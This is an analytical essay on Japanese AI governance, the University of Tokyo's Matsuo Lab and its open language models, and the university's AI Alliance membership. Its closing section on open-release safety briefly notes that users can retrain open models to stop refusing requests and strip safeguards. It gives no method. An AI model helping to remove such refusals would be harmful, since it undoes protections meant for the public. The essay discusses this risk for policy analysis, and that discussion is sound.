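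- developing and adopting international standards
- studying how people and AI work together
- teaching people to use and govern AI
- supporting forums where governments, companies, researchers and citizens can respond quickly to new problems.

IFI's detailed proposals included a system for investigating AI accidents, and rewards such as certification for organisations that share information about them.

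At the summit, the G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. The Institute for Future Initiatives published *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* in September 2023. Ema developed it with Nakagawa and two other outside experts, and they sent a draft to people in industry, universities and government. They asked for continuing discussion forums, for national rules that could work together without being identical, and for a clearer division of responsibility.

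The paper divides responsibility among eight groups, including model developers, data suppliers and public institutions. A developer, for example, owes information to the company that offers the service, and that company owes information to its users. Another group is the general public, which includes people affected by an AI system that somebody else uses. Including them fills part of the gap in the Risk Chain Model, which has no layer for job applicants or defendants. But the paper gives them few specific protections, mainly the user's duty to prevent misuse.

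IFI's March 2023 proposal on AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, is the easiest to trace to an official text. On 1 December, the G7 (2023) ministers published twelve principles for everyone involved with AI, the twelfth being to improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's.

Japan's 2019 principles already included education and literacy, and the AI Strategy Council had called for both in May, although the timing suggests that IFI had some influence. IFI's September paper can't have started the work on principles for all users and developers, because G7 ministers endorsed that work on 7 September and the law firm Atsumi & Sakai's *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) announced the paper's publication on 15 September. Officials could have seen the draft in the summer, but at most IFI seems to have strengthened an idea that already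 had powerful supporters.

G7 governments negotiated the documents of the Hiroshima AI Process, with analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Matsuo's council had promised only to contribute, but the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT (2024) introduced him as chairman of the council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process".

A less prominent proposal, for victims' funds, has made slower progress. In September 2023 IFI suggested considering such funds where AI brings large benefits but some accidents are likely. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who had commented on the draft, proposed a compensation fund at the Expert Panel's first meeting. The second plan includes commitments to keep studying who should be responsible for harm and to expand advice services for victims, but its section on these questions does not include a fund. Six of the panel's sixteen members, including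 Matsuo and Ema, had commented on IFI's paper, so its ideas can reach the panel without anyone crediting IFI.

### The United Nations

Ema was also one of dozens of members of the United Nations advisory body that proposed an international scientific panel on AI in 2024. The General Assembly created the panel the following year, and Matsuo joined it in February 2026. Other people had, however, already suggested an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change before the advisory body made its proposal. As a panel member, Matsuo can influence what governments are told about AI, but the panel only assesses evidence and does not make rules.

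### Does soft law work?

Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the Expert Panel, argued at its first meeting that law always lags behind new technology and that this is not necessarily bad. Courts, contracts and technical measures suit some problems better than a new statute. IFI argues that strict early rules can keep small companies out and leave the market to a few large ones. This is a good reason not to burden every developer, but it is a less convincing objection to the 2024 proposals, which targeted large foundation models.

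IFI also pointed out that companies face pressure from more than governments, since customers can leave, investors can sell their shares and a scandal can ruin a company's reputation. It added that companies in Japan take official guidelines seriously even when nobody enforces them. Ema's proposal to the Expert Panel builds on this idea. She compared her proposal to investment that considers a company's environmental and social record, and called such incentives the key to making soft law effective.

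Investors can reward responsible companies only if they can identify them. IFI accepted that users need information from providers to judge those providers, but the AI Promotion Act does not give users or investors a right to that information. This makes Wright's charge of "ethics-washing" hard to dismiss, since a company can publish principles without showing that it follows them.

Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the Expert Panel, made a similar criticism. He wanted the government to monitor whether companies follow its guidelines, and to have the most influential AI providers report on their progress. In April he pointed out that companies supply information under Article 16 voluntarily, and asked how the government could make its advice more effective as society comes to depend on AI. Okada preferred to make full use of the existing Act, including by quickly investigating serious infringements.

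In its May white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party called for stronger enforcement of the Act and for more than doubling the staff of the office that runs AI policy. Ikegai and Okada both belonged to the party's working group, so their views and the party's are not independent. In July the government promised faster inquiries under Article 16 and a continuing review of the Act. Requiring major providers to hand over information would be the most useful change, because the government cannot otherwise tell whether voluntary compliance is working.

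### Matsuo's company boards

Matsuo has also served on the boards of SoftBank and Panasonic. SoftBank invests heavily in AI and data centres, and a manufacturer such as Panasonic could gain from government support for robots and other machines that use AI. As a director, he has a duty to serve these companies' interests, which government decisions on subsidies and regulation may affect.

The minutes of the panel's first, second and fourth meetings identify the members who work for companies. For example, they list Kunihiro Tanaka, who called for more public-sector work for Japanese AI businesses, as president of the cloud company Sakura Internet. For Matsuo, they list only his university post and omit his connection with SoftBank.

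The minutes do not record a declaration of interests by any member, and they do not show Matsuo arguing for either company. But a chair can affect the outcome without taking a side, and in November Matsuo presented the points for discussion and proposed the working groups. His board seats are public, so the Cabinet Office could easily list members' directorships beside their names and record when someone withdraws from a discussion.

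## Building open models, teaching AI and joining the AI Alliance

Matsuo's laboratory does much of what he urges the government to support. It researches and teaches AI, helps people start companies, and releases language models that anyone can download.

### The cycle behind Matsuo Lab

In a message to prospective researchers, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab says it does basic research, gives lectures, does joint research with companies, and helps startups. Matsuo wants each activity to support the others. Lectures spread what the researchers have learned, and some attendees use it in companies or start their own. If those companies do well, they bring money, skilled people and practical problems back to the university. He hopes this will make Hongo, the district around the main campus, a rival to Silicon Valley.

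The Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab aims to produce 100 startups a year, according to its *Unravel the mysteries of intelligence*. The number of new companies is a poor measure of the plan, because a startup that fails in its second year returns little. A more useful measure would be how much research money and how many joint projects come from companies that former students founded.

The first item in the lab's research programme is world models, which are learned simulations of how an environment responds to actions. A robot with a good world model can test a movement in simulation before trying it for real. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020), co-written by Matsuo, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Standard methods change the program's behaviour very often, which is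 slow and risky on a real machine because someone should check each new version.

Their method, BREMEN, starts from a batch of recorded movements. Several neural networks learn to predict the robot's state after each action, while another learns to copy the recorded behaviour. BREMEN then uses the predictions to simulate the robot and improve the copied behaviour in small steps, because the predictions become unreliable far from the recordings. The robot tries out the improved behaviour, records a new batch, and the cycle repeats. BREMEN learned successful behaviour in five to ten such rounds, compared with hundreds to millions for standard methods. The robots in these tests were also simulated, so the tests did not show whether BREMEN works on physical ones.

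### Courses and certificates

The clearest example of the cycle began with a course on large language models, AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. More than 2,000 people attended it in August 2023. The sessions progressed from writing prompts to training a model and then adjusting it with human feedback. According to a project sheet from NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology, 700 people completed the course, and about 200 of them formed seven teams to build a model of their own.

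About a third of those who attended finished, and about a tenth went on to build something. This is a good result for a course open to working adults, but it doesn't show how much they learned. Engineers from Panasonic and the car-parts maker Denso worked on the model, and some of the volunteers may already have had the skills.

Matsuo has also chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017, according to the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Yutaka Matsuo*. The association runs two certifications. The G test, for people who plan or manage AI projects, covers the basic ideas of deep learning, its business uses, and the related law and ethics. The E certification, for engineers, tests the mathematics and the ability to implement the methods, and candidates must first complete a course the association has approved. The numbers of candidates and passes measure demand for the certificates and what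 candidates knew on the day of the exam. To find out whether the certificates improve anyone's work, the association would need to compare holders with similar people who never took the exam.

### Four language models

The lab, a company that grew out of it and a national consortium have all released open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Models process training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

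| Model | Released | Parameters | Training | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weblab-10B (Matsuo Lab) | August 2023 | 10 billion | From scratch, 600 billion tokens | CC BY-NC 4.0 (no commercial use) |
| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B (ELYZA, a Matsuo Lab spinoff) | June 2024 | 8 billion | Further training of Meta's Llama 3 | Meta's Llama 3 licence (commercial use with conditions) |
| Tanuki-8x8B (Matsuo Lab and volunteers) | August 2024 | 47 billion | From scratch, 1.7 trillion tokens | Apache 2.0 (almost any use) |
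| LLM-jp-4 8B (LLM-jp consortium) | April 2026 | 8.6 billion | From scratch, about 12 trillion tokens | Apache 2.0 |

The lab trained Weblab-10B on Japanese web pages and the Pile, a mostly English collection, according to Ecosyste.ms' *日本語LLMまとめ* ("Overview of Japanese LLMs"). It used this experience to develop Tanuki, with support from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and NEDO through the GENIAC programme. The seven teams competed to build a smaller model between April and August 2024, and the winners built the large model.

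Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues (2025) explain the method in a conference talk, *日本語での対話・作文性能に力点を置いた大規模言語モデルの開発* ("Developing a Large Language Model with an Emphasis on Japanese Dialogue and Writing"). They wanted a model that was good at conversation, but web pages are not written like conversations. An encyclopedia article on Panasonic starts with where the company has its head office, but a user might ask who founded it or how to sell something to it. The developers had existing models rewrite text written by people as questions and answers, summaries, letters and interviews, producing 220 billion tokens of synthetic text.

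The model's score on Japanese MT-Bench, a test in which another AI model marks answers to open-ended questions out of ten, rose clearly after the synthetic text was added. The comparison was between earlier and later stages of training, so some of the gain may have come from training for longer.

Synthetic text can also pass on mistakes. In one of the team's own samples, shop B sells one more apple than bananas, and shop C sells five bananas. The model answer wrongly uses shop C's banana sales to calculate that shop B sells six apples.

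To build the large model, the team copied one part of each layer of the small model eight times and trained the copies to specialise. An added router picks which of these "experts" handle each token. The experts share the rest of the network, so the model has 47 billion parameters rather than 64 billion. It uses only about 13 billion of them at a time.

### How good was Tanuki?

The Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *Developed and released a large-scale language model “Tanuki-8×8B” in the GENIAC project* (2024) compares Tanuki with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the Nejumi Leaderboard 3, a broad test of Japanese ability, Tanuki scored 0.57 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.58. On Japanese MT-Bench, Nishizawa and colleagues report scores of 7.1 for Tanuki and 6.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tanuki's 0.3-point lead there is small, since the same model's score can change by 0.1 or 0.2 from one run to the next.

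The team also ran a blind test in which people saw answers from two of 13 models and chose the better one. Tanuki came fourth, behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time. Its rating was 1,099, compared with 893 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the ratings use the scale common in chess, Tanuki's answer would beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's about three times in four. But most of the judges in the first round of about 1,800 comparisons were Tanuki's developers, who may have recognised its style or liked the qualities they had built into it. Nishizawa and colleagues acknowledge the developers' involvement and say there were too few comparisons for a firm statistical conclusion.

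These results are now out of date. By March 2025, Tanuki had a score of 7.23 on Japanese MT-Bench, compared with 8 for a model from the Japanese company Stockmark.

### Training from scratch or adapting a foreign model

ELYZA began with Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and trained it further for Japanese. Tanuki-8B, the smaller of the two Tanuki models, started from nothing and learned from 1.3 trillion tokens. Nishizawa and colleagues tested both:

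| Model | Nejumi Leaderboard 3 (out of 1) | Japanese MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B | 0.62 | 6.1 |
| Tanuki-8B | 0.52 | 6.6 |

ELYZA's model did better on the broad test, while Tanuki-8B did better on conversation, which its developers had prioritised. Adapting a foreign model is therefore the better choice for a company that needs broad ability quickly and cheaply. However, the company is then bound by Meta's licence and relies on training data it cannot inspect.

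Training from scratch gives developers control over the data and teaches them how to build a model. Learning to build a model mattered more for GENIAC, whose purpose was to strengthen Japan's ability to develop generative AI. Tanuki still relied partly on foreign models, since Microsoft and Nvidia models helped write its synthetic text.

Neither developing a new model nor adapting an existing one had a lasting lead in quality. In the March 2025 comparison, the top model was one Stockmark had developed itself, and the runner-up, with 7.95, was an adaptation of Llama 3.1. The difference between their scores is smaller than the test's normal variation.

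### LLM-jp and the state of Japanese open models in 2026

The University of Tokyo also works on open models outside Matsuo Lab, through LLM-jp. The National Institute of Informatics organises LLM-jp, which had over 2,600 participants in March 2026. Three of the university's researchers have prominent roles in it. Yusuke Miyao leads the group on evaluation and tuning, Yohei Oseki leads the group on the principles behind how the models work, and Kenjiro Taura contributes to parallel computing, which spreads training over many processors.

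The consortium published its first model, with 13 billion parameters, in October 2023 and a preview of a 172-billion-parameter model in September 2024. In the March 2025 comparison, the finished 172-billion-parameter model scored 6.53, lower than Tanuki, which has about a quarter as many parameters.

LLM-jp has since used far more data. The National Institute of Informatics' *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B* covers two models trained on text that outsiders can also obtain. The collection is about 91% English and under 4% Japanese, although the developers adjusted how much they used of each part. These are the results on Japanese MT-Bench, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge:

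| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, closed) | 8.87 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 7.82 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 7.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 7.33 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, closed, August 2024 version) | 7.29 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, open-weight) | 7.14 |

The GPT-5.4 score comes from Kiyomaru and Kodama's model documentation, *llm-jp-4-8b-instruct*. GPT-5.4 marked its own answers, which may have raised its score. Even so, small Japanese open models had overtaken a leading closed model from 2024 but were still well behind one from March 2026. On a wider set of 42 tests, LLM-jp-4 was only about level with gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. These scores are not directly comparable with Tanuki's, because a different model did the marking. LLM-jp plans a model with 332 billion parameters by the end of March 2027.

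### Joining the AI Alliance

The university committed itself to open AI eight months before Tanuki came out, when it joined the AI Alliance. IBM and Meta launched the Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including companies, universities, research funders and NASA. The other Japanese participants at the launch were Keio University, Sony Group, the software company Fenrir, and the AI developers Sakana AI and SoftBank's SB Intuitions.

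In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance set out six objectives:

- create benchmarks, safety tools and a catalogue of tools that experts have vetted
- advance open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones
- support software that lets AI run on more kinds of chips
- build AI skills and support academic research
- inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and "precision regulation"
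- encourage safe open development through new initiatives and events.

It planned a working group for each major topic, a governing board, and a technical committee to oversee projects and standards.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not among the founding members. Their strongest models were closed, so customers could use them but not download them. Many founders had commercial reasons to prefer openness. Meta was already giving away its Llama models, and AMD and Intel would gain if AI software depended less on Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to judge the Alliance more by its tools and models than by its statements, although the founders' arguments may still be right.

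The University of Tokyo gave only a general reason for joining. Hiroaki Aihara, an executive vice president, said it wanted to support open innovation and open science in AI for the benefit of society. SiliconANGLE reported that the university already worked with IBM on quantum computing, which may have helped, though neither side gave it as the reason. The university was also open to working with competitors of IBM and Meta. Three months earlier, the University of Tokyo (2023) had announced an agreement with Microsoft that covered AI research.

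"Founding member" is also a loose term. The University at Buffalo's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024) uses it for a university that joined two months after the launch, as one of 28 new members.

### What membership requires and what Tokyo has contributed

A university can join the AI Alliance's non-profit community for free, but the Alliance expects it to give time, people or other resources to at least one working group or project. The groups meet regularly and expect members to take part, according to the Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*. The published rules set no minimum contribution and no penalty for not taking part, so a university could remain a member while contributing almost nothing.

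No contribution by the University of Tokyo to the AI Alliance is on public record. The Alliance's *AI Open Innovation Day Tokyo* names Keio University and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, but not the University of Tokyo, among the members whose experts spoke at its May 2024 event in Tokyo. The University of Tokyo was also not among the nine initial members when the Alliance started a Japanese chapter in June 2025. Those members included NEC, Panasonic and the National Institute of Informatics (AI Alliance, 2025).

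The university may have participated in ways that are not publicly recorded. Working groups do not publish who attends every meeting, and the Alliance did not name the 20 organisations on its steering committee when it described the committee in 2025. The university also has an indirect connection through LLM-jp, which the Japanese chapter chose as one of the first projects it would support. Miyao, Oseki and Taura work on LLM-jp, but the National Institute of Informatics brought it into the chapter. Tanuki fits the Alliance's aims well, but its developers credit NEDO's funding and not the Alliance.

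Until the university names the working group it belongs to and says what it has done there, its AI Alliance membership is evidence of little more than support for open AI.

### From a coalition to a builder of models

The Alliance has gained members since Tokyo joined. After a year it had over 140 members, 12 working groups and 93 active projects, according to the Acceleration Consortium, a research group at the University of Toronto. By mid-2026 it had 205 organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. The fall in projects may only reflect a different way of counting.

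In June 2025 the Alliance became two non-profit bodies (AI Alliance, 2025). One runs research and education, and the other is a trade association with dues-paying members that now campaigns for open-source AI. The Alliance warns on the association's website that regulation could "significantly block" open models, and it plans to brief the US Congress and government agencies. A university in the free community does not pay for this lobbying, but it counts towards the membership figure that the lobbyists use.

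IBM and Meta were to share the chairs of both boards. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* now lists IBM's Anthony Annunziata as chairman and nobody from Meta, though Meta is still a member. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has left Meta, joined as chief science adviser in April 2026. Nobody from the University of Tokyo is on either board.

LeCun's arrival coincided with the launch of Project Tapestry, the Alliance's attempt to train open models that can compete with the best closed ones. Each participant receives a shared base model, trains it on its own data, and sends back the changes to the model's parameters but not the data. This protects the data better than pooling would, but not perfectly, because the changes can reveal something about the training text. Reviewers check the changes and merge them into the base model, which then goes out for another round. Participants can also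 keep versions adapted to their own language and laws.

The project's *Workshop Report* lists two Japanese attendees at a planning meeting in May 2026, one from the economy ministry and one from a government IT agency. On 1 September the AI Alliance completed a first test, which it called "a first result, not a finished answer". In the test, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only parameters.

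### Is open release safe?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued at the Alliance's launch that openness lets more people work on safety. Outsiders can test an open model without its developer's permission, and can look for the source of a fault if the data are also public. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI, a danger Matsuo considered greater than a machine takeover. A Japanese hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off.

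It helps with the Risk Chain Model too, because a provider that has the parameters can retrain the model to correct an unfair result.

The argument against open models is that nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If researchers find that a closed model helps criminals, its developer can block the requests or withdraw the model, whereas the developer of an open model can publish a safer version but can't stop people from keeping the old one. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests, and the developer has no record of how they use it. This weakens IFI's division of responsibility, under which a developer informs the company that offers the service, because the developer of an open model may not know which companies offer services based on it.

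Tapestry's designers want to be able to undo a bad contribution to the shared base. Undoing it would fix the next version but not the copies participants had already downloaded.

The danger added by releasing an open model depends on what it can do that existing open models cannot. Tanuki performed about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, when people could already download stronger models, so its release cannot have added much danger. The same is probably true of LLM-jp-4, even though Kiyomaru and Kodama warn that its developers have not tuned it to give safe answers. Anyone who uses it in a public service would need to add that protection.

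The case for open release is weaker for Tapestry, because the Alliance wants it to match the most capable models. If it had a new dangerous ability, everyone would get access to that ability at once, and the current plan leaves much of the safety work to each participant. Before releasing the base model, the Alliance should have outside experts test it with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and should be willing to keep the parameters private if the results are bad.
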